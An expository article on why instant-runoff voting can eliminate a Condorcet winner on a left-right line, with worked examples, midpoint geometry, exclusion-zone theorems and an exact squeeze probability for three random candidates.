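# Why instant-runoff elections can eliminate a Condorcet winner in left-right spatial models

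## Background: the instant-runoff count, the Condorcet winner and the left-right line

In instant-runoff voting (IRV), voters rank the candidates for a single seat. Officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest first preferences, transfer each of that candidate's ballots to the voter's next remaining choice, and repeat until someone has a majority. Australia elects its House of Representatives this way, and Maine and Alaska use it for federal elections. One long-standing objection to IRV is that it can eliminate a centrist first even when a majority prefers that candidate to each rival.

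An instant-runoff count can eliminate a Condorcet winner in an election with just twelve voters. The example below comes from the Melbourne mathematician E. J. Nanson, who read a paper on voting methods to the Royal Society of Victoria in October 1882, published as *Methods of election* (1883). Nanson called the candidates A, B and C. They are renamed Left, Right and Center here because the ballots fit a left-right line.

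| | 5 voters | 3 voters | 4 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Left | Center | Right |
| 2nd | Center | Right | Center |
| 3rd | Right | Left | Left |

Center would beat Left 7 votes to 5 and Right 8 votes to 4 in two-candidate races. Under IRV, Center is eliminated first and Right wins.

### The count

A first preference is the highest-ranked candidate on a ballot among those still in the count. In the first round, Left has five first preferences, Right has four and Center has three. Nobody has the seven needed for a majority of the twelve ballots, so the count removes Center, who has the fewest. All three of Center's ballots rank Right next, so they pass to Right, who wins the second round by seven to five.

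Nine of the twelve voters ranked Center second. The count never uses those second preferences, because a ballot's second preference counts only after its first choice is eliminated, and Center was eliminated before the first choices on those nine ballots.

Real voters often leave candidates off their ballots. When every candidate on such a truncated ballot has been eliminated, the ballot is "exhausted" and drops out of the count, so the final majority is a majority of the ballots still active. McCune and Wilson (2026) point out in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?* that with three candidates, a ballot ranking two is equivalent to a complete ballot, because the third place is obvious. The only truncated ballots that matter in that case are bullet votes, which rank just one candidate.

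Americans mostly call instant-runoff voting (IRV) "ranked-choice voting", though other rules also use ranked ballots. "Alternative vote" and "preferential voting" are common elsewhere. Academic papers often use "the Hare method" or "the Hare system", after Thomas Hare, the Victorian reformer who promoted ranked ballots for electing several members at once. Hare's multi-seat system is the single transferable vote, in which a candidate needs a quota of votes to win a seat. Votes above the quota transfer to other candidates, and when no new candidate reaches the quota, the count eliminates the lowest one. With one seat, the usual quota is a bare majority and surplus votes don't matter, which is why Grofman and Feld describe IRV as the single transferable vote restricted to choosing one candidate.

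IRV is also closely related to the two-round election, in which the top two candidates from the first poll meet in a second. With three candidates, the two methods pick the same winner, provided everyone votes again and nobody changes their mind. Nanson built the twelve-voter example, in the chapter *Methods of the Second Class*, as an objection to the French two-round system.

### The Condorcet winner

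A pairwise contest compares how many voters rank each of two candidates above the other, regardless of where they rank anyone else. On the twelve ballots, Center beats Left 7–5, with its own three voters and Right's four, and beats Right 8–4, with its own three and Left's five. Right beats Left 7–5, which is also the result of the last round of the IRV count.

A candidate who wins every one of these head-to-head contests is the Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. There can be at most one, since two would each have to beat the other, and there may be none. McCune and Wilson illustrate the IRV count with 19 ballots over candidates A, B and C. On those ballots A beats B by 10–9, B beats C by 14–5, and C beats A by 13–6, so whoever wins the election, a majority prefers another candidate.

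A Condorcet failure occurs when a Condorcet winner exists but the rule elects another candidate. Under IRV, this happens only if the Condorcet winner is eliminated before the last round, because the last round is a pairwise contest that the Condorcet winner would win. With three candidates, that elimination must happen in the first round. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) notes that a Condorcet winner who loses a three-way IRV race therefore always had the fewest first-place votes, as Nick Begich did in Alaska.

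By the same reasoning, IRV cannot elect a candidate who loses every pairwise contest, because that candidate would lose the last round (leaving ties aside). In the twelve-voter election that candidate is Left, who has the most first preferences and would have won under plurality voting. Nanson credited IRV with electing at worst the second-best of three candidates. The guarantee weakens as the number of candidates grows. In his chapter on IRV, which he called Ware's method, Nanson imagined a long list of candidates in which a majority prefers each candidate to any candidate further down. IRV can eliminate them in order from the top until only the bottom two are left, and then it elects the second-worst.

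### Putting the voters on a line

Studying when and how often IRV eliminates a Condorcet winner requires a model of how voters are likely to rank the candidates. The usual choice is the spatial model. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, traces its formal version to the economist Duncan Black in the 1940s and its popularity to Anthony Downs's 1957 work on two parties competing for a majority. In its simplest form, every voter and candidate has a position on a left-right line, and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. A voter at *v* prefers a candidate at *x* to one at *y* when |*v* − *x*| < |*v* − *y*|.

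Nanson's ballots fit a left-right line. On a scale from 0 to 10, Left can be at 1, Center at 6 and Right at 9, with each voter at the same position as their favorite. The three voters at 6 are three units from Right and five from Left, so they rank Right second, as in the table. The other two groups' rankings also match the table.

The basic model makes several assumptions, each of which affects the results. Candidates have fixed positions. Black simplified in the same way in the passage reproduced in *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948*, where he took the candidates as having already offered themselves and did not ask why they stood where they did. Voters care only about their distance from each candidate, so no candidate gains from being honest, famous or an incumbent.

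Ballots in the model are also complete, meaning that every voter ranks all the candidates, but this is false of many real elections. To make some of their simulated voters behave like American ones, McCune and Wilson gave each of those voters a 0.35 probability of casting a bullet vote, which ranks only one candidate.

Finally, voters are sincere, meaning that they rank the candidates in their true order. This assumption decides the outcome of the twelve-voter election. Suppose two of Left's five supporters foresee that Right will win and move Center to the top of their ballots. The first count becomes Center 5, Right 4, Left 3. Left is eliminated, the remaining three ballots pass to Center, and Center wins 8–4, which all five of Left's supporters prefer to a win for Right. Real voters may not know enough to do this.

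### Single-peaked preferences

Many results about the line require only single-peaked preferences, not exact distances. Preferences are single-peaked when all voters agree on the left-right order of the candidates and each voter likes candidates less the farther they are from the voter's favorite in either direction. A graph of how much a voter likes each candidate, with the candidates in left-right order along the bottom, has one peak and falls on both sides.

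Three candidates allow six rankings, and single-peakedness rules out two of them.

| Ranking | Single-peaked with Center in the middle? |
|---|---|
| Left, Center, Right | yes |
| Center, Left, Right | yes |
| Center, Right, Left | yes |
| Right, Center, Left | yes |
| Left, Right, Center | no |
| Right, Left, Center | no |

The left-right line excludes the two rankings that put Center last. Center lies between Left and Right, so a voter whose favorite is Left cannot like Right better than Center.

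Ranking by distance always gives single-peaked preferences, but single-peaked preferences need not follow distance. If voters rank by distance, a voter at 6 on the scale above must rank Right second. Single-peakedness alone would also let that voter rank Left second, because Left and Right lie on opposite sides of the voter's favorite and single-peakedness restricts only the order of candidates on the same side.

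### Black's theorem

Black published the central result about single-peaked preferences in 1948. If the number of voters is odd, the position of the median voter, who has equally many voters on each side, beats every other position by majority vote. Black's examples included questions with a natural numerical scale, such as the school-leaving age. In *Duncan Black*, a lecture on Black's article, Vlek (2009) asked how well the idea carries over to candidates.

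If voters rank candidates by distance, the candidate nearest the median voter beats every other candidate head-to-head, even when no candidate stands exactly at the median. Suppose X is the nearest candidate and a rival, Y, stands to the right of X. Voters to the left of the midpoint between X and Y prefer X. The median voter is nearer to X, so the median voter and everyone further left are on X's side of the midpoint. Together they are more than half of the electorate, so X beats Y. If Y stands to the left of X, the same argument works with the directions swapped. X therefore beats every rival and is the Condorcet winner.

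So on a line a Condorcet winner always exists, apart from ties. Two candidates equally far from the median voter can tie, and so can two candidates when the number of voters is even and the two middle voters disagree about which they prefer. Nanson's election has twelve voters, but the sixth and seventh from the left both support Center, so this second kind of tie does not affect Center.

If preferences are single-peaked but do not follow distance exactly, a Condorcet winner still exists. When voters are ordered from left to right by their first choices, the winner is the middle voter's first choice. This candidate beats any rival to the right because a majority of voters have either this candidate or someone further left as their first choice, and all of them prefer this candidate to the rival. The same argument applies to rivals on the left. The winner need not be the candidate nearest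 the median voter.

With three candidates and complete, single-peaked ballots, IRV can eliminate a Condorcet winner only if that candidate is Center. If Left is the Condorcet winner, a majority of voters rank Left above Center. The only permitted ranking in the table with Left above Center has Left first, so Left has a majority of first preferences and wins in the first round. The same argument applies to Right.

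These results apply only in one dimension. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) note that Black's result no longer holds when two or more separate issues, such as economic policy and immigration, divide the candidates. They found conditions under which a comparable result holds for the mean voter instead of the median voter, but only if overturning the mean voter's favorite position requires a 64 percent majority.

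Black's theorem identifies the candidate whom a majority prefers to each rival, but that candidate does not win under every voting rule. *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* (2025) considers voters spread evenly over a line from 0 to 1. A candidate at 1/2 is then a Condorcet winner, yet neither IRV nor plurality always elects a Condorcet winner. The proof above does not use the number of voters who rank X first, but IRV uses that number to decide whether to eliminate X. The number depends on how close the neighboring candidates stand, because X's first-choice supporters are the voters between the points halfway to each neighbor.

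### Early critics, and the name

According to Nanson, the method had already been mentioned by Condorcet, "but only to be condemned". Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll, made the same objection before Nanson, in *A discussion of the various methods of elections* (December 1873). His example has eleven electors and four candidates, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Two electors rank *a* first. The other nine rank *a* second and divide their first preferences equally among *b*, *c* and *d*, so *a* beats each rival 8–3. But *a* has the fewest first preferences and is eliminated first, and *c* eventually wins.

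Dodgson's ballots do not fit a left-right line. Supporters of *b*, *c* and *d* all rank *a* second, so *a* would have to be next to all three, but a candidate on a line has at most two neighbors. Instant-runoff can therefore eliminate a broadly acceptable candidate even when preferences do not fit a line, and the left-right model describes one way this can happen. Nanson, an early critic, showed that the method could reject the best candidate, but he still called it a great improvement on the single vote and, because it was so simple, "extremely suitable for political elections".

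"Center squeeze" is now the usual term for a Condorcet failure in which a centrist is eliminated because candidates on both sides have more first preferences. The name goes back to Samuel Merrill, who ran computer simulations of voting rules in the 1980s. In *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems*, Merrill (1984) described a centrist "squeezed by surrounding opponents" who gets few first-place votes and is eliminated under the Hare system. A year later, in *A statistical model for Condorcet efficiency using simulation under spatial model assumptions*, Merrill described a "squeeze effect" that was particularly strong under plurality, runoff and Hare.

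## Geometry: how midpoints between candidates decide the first count

With three candidates on a left-right line, two midpoints divide the first preferences, one between the left and middle candidates and the other between the middle and right candidates. What Merrill called a squeeze occurs when so few voters lie between these midpoints that the middle candidate comes last.

### From positions to first preferences

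Let L, C and R be the candidates' positions, from left to right, and also their names. Voters to the left of the midpoint (L + C)/2 prefer L to C, and those to the right prefer C to L. Similarly, the midpoint (C + R)/2 separates voters who prefer C to R from those who prefer R to C.

To turn positions into vote shares, let F(x) be the share of voters who stand at x or further left. F is 0 at the far left, 1 at the far right and 1/2 at the median voter. The first-preference shares are then:

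| Candidate | Voters who rank the candidate first | Share of first preferences |
|---|---|---|
| L | left of (L + C)/2 | F((L + C)/2) |
| C | between the midpoints | F((C + R)/2) − F((L + C)/2) |
| R | right of (C + R)/2 | 1 − F((C + R)/2) |

The formulas assume a very large electorate, so a single voter exactly on a midpoint makes no difference. *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization* (Atkinson and Ganz, 2023) uses a simpler version that places the middle candidate at the median voter's position, set to 0, so the midpoints are at L/2 and R/2.

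The stretch between the two midpoints is C's support interval. Its width is

(C + R)/2 − (L + C)/2 = (R − L)/2.

C's position cancels out of the interval's width, which depends only on the positions of the flanking candidates, L and R. C's position determines where the interval lies, and F determines how many voters are in it.

The same midpoints decide C's head-to-head contests. As in the proof of Black's theorem, the candidate the median voter prefers wins. C beats L if the median voter is to the right of (L + C)/2, and beats R if the median voter is to the left of (C + R)/2. So C is the Condorcet winner exactly when the median voter is inside C's support interval, however many other voters are there. To survive the first count, though, C needs enough voters in the interval to outnumber the supporters of at least one of L and R.

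### What the first count reveals about a squeezed candidate

With three candidates, a Condorcet failure always means that the middle candidate was eliminated after the first count. An outer Condorcet winner always wins, because L beats C only if F((L + C)/2) is more than 1/2, and that is also L's share of first preferences. The same argument applies to the outermost candidate in a field of any size, since that candidate has only one neighbor and therefore only one midpoint. Grofman and Feld (2004), in *If you like the alternative vote (a.k.a. the instant runoff)*, use it to show that among four parties with no majority, the Condorcet winner must be one of the inner two.

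A squeezed middle candidate always has less than a third of the first preferences, because the smallest of three unequal shares is below a third. If C is a Condorcet winner in the middle and has a quarter or less, C is always eliminated first. L and R then have at least three quarters between them, and each has less than half, since C would beat both. So each has more than a quarter, and C is last. Between a quarter and a third, C's survival depends on how evenly L and R divide the rest.

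If preferences are single-peaked, the first count alone can reveal a center squeeze. If C comes last and neither L nor R has a majority, C would have beaten either one head-to-head, because all of R's voters prefer C to L and all of L's voters prefer C to R.

The first count also limits the size of those wins. C's supporters vote for C in both contests, while L's supporters do so only against R and R's only against L, so C's two head-to-head percentages add up to 100 plus C's percentage of first preferences. A squeezed candidate has less than a third of first preferences and so averages less than two thirds of the vote in the two contests.

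An example from the Center for Election Science, which favors approval voting (voters mark every candidate they find acceptable), comes close to that ceiling. A conservative has 35 percent of first preferences, a liberal 33 and a centrist 32. The centrist would get 65 percent against the conservative and 67 against the liberal, but IRV eliminates the centrist and the liberal wins. If C instead had 2 percent of first preferences and each opponent had 49, C would still be the Condorcet winner, but would beat each opponent by only 51 to 49.

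### A worked example

Suppose voters are spread evenly over a line from 0 to 1, so F(x) = x. L stands at 0.30, C at 0.52 and R at 0.68. C is by far the nearest candidate to the median voter, who is at 0.50.

The midpoint between L and C is 0.41, and the midpoint between C and R is 0.60. In the first count, L has 41 percent, C has 19 and R has 40, so C is eliminated. The midpoint between L and R is 0.49, which divides C's supporters. The 8 percent of voters between 0.41 and 0.49 go to L, and the 11 percent between 0.49 and 0.60 go to R.

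| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| First count | 41 | 19 | 40 |
| Second count | 49 | – | 51 |

R wins, although C would beat R by 60 to 40 and L by 59 to 41. Once C is eliminated, the median voter's preference between L and R decides the result, and R is slightly closer to that voter (0.18 away, compared with 0.20 for L).

Bullet votes would leave this first count unchanged, but they would shrink C's head-to-head wins. C's 59 percent against L comes from the 19 percent who rank C first and the 40 percent who rank R first. If more than 45 percent of R's supporters ranked nobody else, L would beat C head-to-head, and C would no longer be the Condorcet winner on the ballots cast. At the 35 percent rate that McCune and Wilson used in their simulations, C would still win both contests, by 45 to 41 against L and by about 46 to 40 against R.

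### Moving the flanking candidates

If L moves to 0.10 and R to 0.90 while C and the voters stay where they are, the midpoints shift to 0.31 and 0.71, and the first count becomes L 31, C 40, R 29. R is eliminated, all of R's ballots pass to C, and C wins by 69 to 31. C was already the Condorcet winner before the move, and C's first preferences more than doubled only because both opponents moved further away.

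C needs to overtake only one opponent, so a move by L alone can be enough:

| L's position | R's position | L | C | R | IRV winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 41 | 19 | 40 | R |
| 0.10 | 0.68 | 31 | 29 | 40 | R |
| 0.05 | 0.68 | 28.5 | 31.5 | 40 | C |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 31 | 40 | 29 | C |

Each time L moves 0.02 to the left, one percent of the electorate switches from L to C, which narrows the gap between them by two points. With L at 0.05, C moves ahead of L, receives all of L's ballots when L is eliminated, and beats R by 60 to 40. A centrist can therefore win because an opponent is extreme, even if that opponent had no chance of winning. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2023) prove in *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting* that when C stands at 0.50, the tipping point comes with flanking candidates at 1/6 and 5/6.

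Moving C between the flanking candidates has much less effect. With voters spread uniformly on a line of length 1, vote shares equal lengths of the line, so C's share is (R − L)/2 wherever C stands between L and R. If C moves 0.02 to the right, C gains one percent of the electorate from R and loses one percent to L. With L at 0.30 and R at 0.68, C's share stays at 19 percent. The move shifts votes from R to L, but it can't bring either of them down to 19 percent, because L always keeps the 30 percent of voters to its left and R always keeps the 32 percent to its right.

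Atkinson and Ganz give a similar example on a line from −1 to 1, with L at −0.4 and R at 0.5. A candidate anywhere between them gets 22.5 percent of the vote, while L gets at least 30 percent and R at least 25. The middle candidate therefore cannot avoid elimination by choosing a different position between the two.

An even spread of voters is artificial. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that their results for uniform voters also hold for any distribution of voters if voters judge distance by how many voters stand between them and a candidate. A position of 0.30 then means that 30 percent of the electorate is further left. But if voters judge by distance along the line itself, C's share depends on how concentrated voters are in the support interval.

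### The shape of the electorate

If C is at 0, L at −1 and R at 1, C's support interval runs from −0.5 to 0.5. If voters follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, about 69 percent are to the left of 0.5 and about 31 percent are to the left of −0.5. C gets the difference, about 38 percent, and leads the first count.

Now suppose the voters form two equal clusters, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, one centered at −1 and the other at 1. McCune and Wilson used this electorate, among others, to represent polarization. Each edge of C's support interval is now one standard deviation from the center of the nearer cluster, so only about 16 percent of each cluster falls inside the interval. C gets about 16 percent of the vote, L and R get about 42 percent each, and C is eliminated, even though the candidates have not moved and C is still the Condorcet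 winner.

In both electorates, as the flanking candidates L and R move in or out, they each get half of the votes that don't go to C, so C survives the first count with more than a third of the vote.

| Positions of L and R | C's share, standard normal voters | C's share, two clusters |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 20% | 6% |
| −1 and 1 | 38% | 16% |
| −1.5 and 1.5 | 55% | 31% |
| −2 and 2 | 68% | 50% |

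A center squeeze can happen without polarized voters. With flanking candidates at −0.5 and 0.5, C gets only about 20 percent of a normal electorate, even though voters are densest where C stands. Polarized voters also don't guarantee a squeeze, since C gets half of the clustered electorate when L and R stand at −2 and 2, well outside the clusters. C's share depends on how many voters are in the middle relative to where the flanking candidates stand. Doubling all voter and candidate distances on the line would leave every share in the table unchanged.

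This makes the effect of growing polarization hard to predict, because more extreme voters may also bring more extreme candidates. Atkinson and Ganz separate the two effects in a model where one candidate stands at the median voter and the other two are drawn at random, one from the voters on the left and one from those on the right. They start with voters spread evenly from −1 to 1. The left and right candidates must stand within that range, so their midpoints with the middle candidate lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and voters further out never rank the middle candidate first. On average, the middle candidate gets a quarter of the voters on each side.

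Suppose half of the voters between −0.5 and 0 move to positions between −1 and −0.5. The left-wing candidate is now likely to be further left, which helps the middle candidate, but many of the voters near the middle candidate have moved away. The second effect is larger, so the middle candidate's average share of left-wing voters falls from 25 percent to about 16 percent.

Suppose instead that half of the right-wing voters between 0.5 and 0.75 move to between 0.75 and 1. None of them would have chosen the middle candidate even before the move. The only effect is that the right-wing candidate tends to stand further right, which raises the middle candidate's average share of right-wing voters slightly, from 25 percent to about 27. In this model, a centrist loses support when moderate voters become more extreme and gains a little when already extreme voters become more so. Atkinson and Ganz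 think the first pattern fits recent American polarization better, citing survey data showing that the medians of the two parties' supporters have moved apart.

If the clusters are unequal and the left one holds 60 percent of the voters, the median voter moves from 0 to about −0.52. With L and R at −1 and 1, a candidate at 0 is no longer the Condorcet winner, because L has a bare majority of first preferences. A candidate at −0.5 is the Condorcet winner and gets about 21 percent of first preferences, compared with 16 percent for the candidate at 0 when the clusters were equal. McCune and Wilson (2025), in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, explain that a lopsided electorate tends to help the centrist because the centrist is likely to stand on the slope of the larger cluster, where there are more voters to win. In this example the centrist is still eliminated, since L has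 about 41 percent and R about 38. McCune and Wilson also remark that in one-dimensional models with three candidates, the middle candidate often comes last even when nearest to the median voter.

### Larger fields

With more than three candidates, each elimination changes the midpoints before the next count. The midpoints on either side of the eliminated candidate are replaced by a single midpoint between the two neighbors. This new midpoint lies inside the eliminated candidate's old support interval, so that candidate's voters to the left of it go to the left neighbor and those to the right go to the right neighbor. No other candidate gains votes. If the eliminated candidate was at one end of the line, the only neighbor gets all of that candidate's votes.

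A centrist therefore gains votes when a neighboring candidate is eliminated. When a more distant candidate is eliminated, the centrist gains nothing and may fall behind, because the votes can go to a candidate flanking the centrist. Eliminations don't affect who the Condorcet winner is, since head-to-head results don't depend on who else is running.

Both outcomes can occur with nearly the same candidates. Take uniform voters from 0 to 1 again, with L at 0.36, C at 0.56 and R at 0.82. C is the Condorcet winner, but the first count is L 46, C 23, R 31. C goes out, and L beats R by 59 to 41. Now add a fourth candidate, E, on the far left:

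| | E at 0.04 | E at 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| First count | E 20, L 26, C 23, R 31 | E 26, L 20, C 23, R 31 |
| First elimination | E | L |
| Second count | L 46, C 23, R 31 | E 36, C 33, R 31 |
| Second elimination | C | R |
| Last round | L 59, R 41 | C 64, E 36 |

E takes votes only from L, so C starts with 23 percent in both elections. When E stands at 0.04, E is eliminated first and all of E's votes return to L, which leaves C last, as C would be without E. When E stands at 0.16, E takes enough votes from L to put L last instead. Eliminating L moves the left end of C's support interval from 0.46 to 0.36. C gains another 10 percent of the electorate, moves just ahead of R, and then wins easily.

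Grofman and Feld describe both possibilities in their analysis of four parties. Suppose the Condorcet winner is third in the first count. If the extreme party on the opposite side is last, its votes go to the moderate party on that side, and the Condorcet winner is certain to be eliminated next. If that moderate party is last, the Condorcet winner may pick up enough of its votes to survive.

The shape of the electorate matters in these longer counts too. Tomlinson and colleagues place four candidates at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.85 and compare three electorates, all symmetric around 0.5, so the candidate at 0.4 is the Condorcet winner each time. When voters are spread uniformly, the first count is 25, 10, 27.5 and 37.5 percent. The candidate at 0.3 is eliminated, and the two neighbors gain 5 points each. The candidate at 0.2 is eliminated next, with 30 percent against 32.5 for the candidate at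 0.4, who then wins the last round by 62.5 to 37.5. The candidate at 0.4 also wins when voters are concentrated near the center, but the candidate at 0.2 wins when they are concentrated near the two ends.

A crowded center can be less dangerous for a centrist than the first count suggests. Several moderates close together have narrow support intervals at first, but as some are eliminated, the intervals of the rest widen. The last moderate left may have enough support to outlast the extremes, and Tomlinson and colleagues build their main theorem on this step. The order of eliminations can also hurt a centrist. In a five-candidate example from Grofman and Feld, a centrist leads the first count but is eliminated before the last round because the early transfers all go to the flanking candidates.

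## Theorems: when a centrist must survive and when a centrist must lose

Tomlinson and colleagues proved the main theorem about IRV on a line. It assumes that voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If at least one candidate stands between 1/6 and 5/6, the IRV winner stands there too, no matter how many candidates run or where the others are. They call a range with this property an exclusion zone, because a candidate inside it keeps everyone outside it from winning.

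### The proof for evenly spread voters

For someone outside the zone to win, the count would have to eliminate the last remaining candidate inside it. The proof shows that this candidate can never have the fewest votes.

Suppose first that X has opponents on both sides. The nearest one on the left is below 1/6 and the nearest one on the right is above 5/6, so they are more than 2/3 apart. X's share of the vote is half the distance between them, which is more than a third. When at least three candidates remain, the last-place candidate has at most a third, so X is not last.

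Now suppose X has opponents on only one side, say the right. The nearest of them is above 5/6 and X is at 1/6 or higher, so the midpoint between them is above 1/2. Everyone to the left of that midpoint votes for X, which gives X a majority. The same argument works if all the opponents are on the left. In a plain-language summary, Tomlinson and colleagues write that the extreme candidates are too far from the last moderate to "squeeze them out".

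No symmetric interval narrower than the one from 1/6 to 5/6 is an exclusion zone. For example, candidates at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 get 35, 30 and 35 percent of first choices, so the count eliminates the candidate at the median, and the winner is at 0.2 or 0.8. The interval from 0.21 to 0.79 is not an exclusion zone, because it contains a candidate but not the winner. The same construction works when the outer candidates are only slightly more than 1/6 from the ends.

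Wider symmetric intervals do have the property, because the argument gets easier when the opponents are further out. So if nobody stands between 1/6 and 5/6, the candidate nearest 1/2 wins. With evenly spread voters, a Condorcet winner outside the zone therefore always wins under IRV. If a Condorcet winner loses, both that candidate and the IRV winner must be inside the zone.

### A guarantee for the zone

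The theorem does not determine which candidate in the zone wins. The zone contains two thirds of the voters, so it defines "moderate" loosely. In the earlier example with L at 0.30, C at 0.52 and R at 0.68, all three candidates are inside it. R's victory is consistent with the theorem, even though 60 percent of voters prefer C to R.

A candidate exactly at the median can lose to someone close to the edge of the zone. With opponents at 0.17 and 0.83, the median candidate gets 33 percent of the vote and each opponent gets 33.5 percent. Whichever opponent wins, only 17 percent of voters are further out on that side.

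The theorem is most useful when there are many candidates. If candidates' positions are random and uniform, the chance that all of them fall outside the zone is (1/3)^k for k candidates, which is 1 in 27 for three candidates and 1 in 243 for five. As the number of candidates grows, IRV almost never elects anyone from the outer sixths of the line, though it can still fail to elect the most central candidate.

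The proof also requires complete ballots. Suppose candidates at 0.10, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.90 start with 27.5, 20, 5, 20 and 27.5 percent. With complete ballots, the three moderates' votes transfer to one of them, who wins. If all the moderates' supporters ranked only one candidate, their ballots would drop out when that candidate was eliminated. The candidates at 0.45 and 0.55 would each stay at 20 percent, and one of the two extreme candidates would win. If only 35 percent of the moderates' supporters did this, a moderate would still win. Tomlinson and colleagues leave the general case of truncated ballots as an open question.

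### Moderate, polarized and hyper-polarized electorates

The proof extends to any electorate that is symmetric around 1/2. As before, F(x) is the share of voters at x or further left. Take an interval from c to 1 − c, and suppose one candidate is left inside it, at x. The worst case for that candidate is to have opponents just outside both ends of the interval. The interval is an exclusion zone if the candidate would get more than a third of the vote even then, wherever in the interval x is:

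F((x + 1 − c)/2) − F((x + c)/2) > 1/3 for every x from c to 1/2.

The result for positions to the right of 1/2 follows by symmetry. Tomlinson and colleagues simplify this condition for two kinds of electorate and prove a reverse result for a third.

In a moderate electorate, voter density never decreases toward the center. The last candidate in the interval therefore has the least support when positioned at the interval's edge, where voters are sparsest. The condition holds if no more than a sixth of voters lie beyond each end, so the middle two thirds of the electorate always form an exclusion zone. When voters are concentrated toward the center, this zone is narrower than with evenly spread voters.

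In a polarized electorate, voters become sparser toward the center, so the last moderate is now weakest at 1/2. As long as fewer than a third of voters are to the left of 1/4, there is still an exclusion zone for any c up to 2(F⁻¹(1/3) − 1/4), where F⁻¹(1/3) is the position with a third of the electorate to its left. The zone widens as polarization grows, which weakens the guarantee because fewer candidates are ruled out.

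The result reverses in a hyper-polarized electorate, where more than a third of voters are to the left of 1/4 and, by symmetry, more than a third are to the right of 3/4. Let c be at least 2F⁻¹(1/3), which is now less than 1/2. If at least one candidate stands between 0 and c and at least one between 1 − c and 1, the winner must come from one of those two outer ranges. The last remaining candidate in the left range has the least support when standing at 0 with a rival just to the right of c, but still gets everyone to the left of c/2, which is at least a third of voters. By symmetry, the last remaining candidate in the right range also gets at least a third, so the count eliminates everyone in between.

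To see how the guarantee changes, suppose voters are spread evenly within the middle half of the line and evenly within the two outer quarters, but with different densities. The theorems then give:

| Voters in the two outer quarters | Type of electorate | Result under IRV |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | moderate | If anyone stands between 0.21 and 0.79, the winner does |
| 50% | uniform | If anyone stands between 0.17 and 0.83, the winner does |
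| 60% | polarized | If anyone stands between 0.08 and 0.92, the winner does |
| 80% | hyper-polarized | Nobody between 0.42 and 0.58 can win if there is a candidate on each side of that range |

A median candidate at 1/2 with opponents at 0 and 1 has a support interval from 1/4 to 3/4. If more than two thirds of voters are in the outer quarters of the line, this interval holds less than a third of them, and the median candidate loses even to opponents at the far ends. Opponents closer to the center leave the median candidate with even less support. The median candidate is the Condorcet winner in all of these elections.

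Tomlinson and colleagues illustrate the threshold with the Beta(α, α) distributions, which are symmetric on the interval from 0 to 1. Voters are spread evenly when α = 1, concentrate in the center when α is above 1, and concentrate at the ends when α is below 1. The crossover is at α = 1/2, where exactly a third of voters are to the left of 1/4, a third in the middle half, and a third to the right of 3/4. For α between 1/2 and 1, the electorate is polarized but IRV still has an exclusion zone. Below 1/2, sufficiently central candidates cannot win once both sides have a candidate.

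Under the theorem, someone other than the most central candidates wins in a hyper-polarized electorate. The winner need not be an extremist, because the two outer ranges labeled "both extremes" can include fairly central candidates. In the table's last row, the left range includes a candidate at 0.41.

The hyper-polarized result also depends on the line having ends. In the earlier example with two clusters of voters on an unbounded line, C got half the vote once L and R stood well outside the clusters, but no opponent can stand that far out on a line from 0 to 1.

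Real electorates are rarely symmetric. Tomlinson and colleagues expect the same squeezing argument to give exclusion zones for asymmetric electorates, though the formulas may be less simple. But a candidate at the median can lose in any electorate with a smooth distribution of voters, because two opponents close enough on either side can reduce that candidate's share of first-choice votes to almost nothing.

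### An exact rate for three random candidates

Exclusion zones limit where the winner can stand but do not show how often IRV eliminates a Condorcet winner. The exact rate is calculated here for three candidates placed uniformly at random on a line, with voters spread evenly along it. *3-Candidate Instant Runoff Voting*, a page on a website that campaigns for range voting, credits this model to Quas and points out that its probabilities are volumes of polytopes (solids with flat faces), so they are exact fractions.

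As before, L, C and R are the positions from left to right. Three independent draws can fall in any of six orders, so the ordered positions have a constant density of 6. A center squeeze requires four inequalities, each of which follows from the midpoints between the candidates:

| Inequality | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L + C < 1 | C beats L head-to-head |
| C + R > 1 | C beats R head-to-head |
| R − L < L + C | C has fewer first preferences than L |
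| R − L < 2 − C − R | C has fewer first preferences than R |

To find the volume of this region, fix C and measure the area of the pairs (L, R) that satisfy all four. For C up to 1/2, the area is:

- 0 when C is at most 1/4
- (2C − 1/2)² when C is between 1/4 and 1/3
- C² − 1/12 when C is between 1/3 and 1/2

Integrating the second expression gives 1/1296 and integrating the third gives 20/1296. The right half of the line contributes the same amount, so the total volume is 42/1296, or 7/216. Multiplying by the density of 6 gives 7/36. IRV therefore eliminates the Condorcet winner in about 19.4 percent of elections in this model.

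Tomlinson and colleagues' formula for the density of IRV winners at each point on the line in the same model provides a check on the area formula. At the median, the density is 2. Under a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner, it would be 3, because any of the three candidates could be the one at the median and that candidate would always win. So a candidate at the median wins two thirds of the time under IRV and loses one third of the time. At C = 1/2 the area formula gives 1/6, and doubling this because either opponent could be the one on the left gives the same 1/3 chance of losing.

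The overall rate of 19.4 percent combines two cases. The Condorcet winner is the candidate nearest 1/2, and each of the other two is equally likely to be on either side of that candidate. In half of all elections, both are on the same side, and the Condorcet winner has a majority of first preferences. In the other half, the Condorcet winner is in the middle, and IRV eliminates that candidate 7/18 of the time, or about 39 percent.

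The risk is greatest for the most central Condorcet winners. Dividing the chance of a squeeze at each position by the chance that a candidate there is the Condorcet winner gives:

| Position of the Condorcet winner | Chance that IRV eliminates this candidate |
|---|---|
| 0.25 or below | 0% |
| 0.30 | 5.6% |
| 0.35 | 16.0% |
| 0.40 | 24.0% |
| 0.45 | 29.4% |
| 0.50 | 33.3% |

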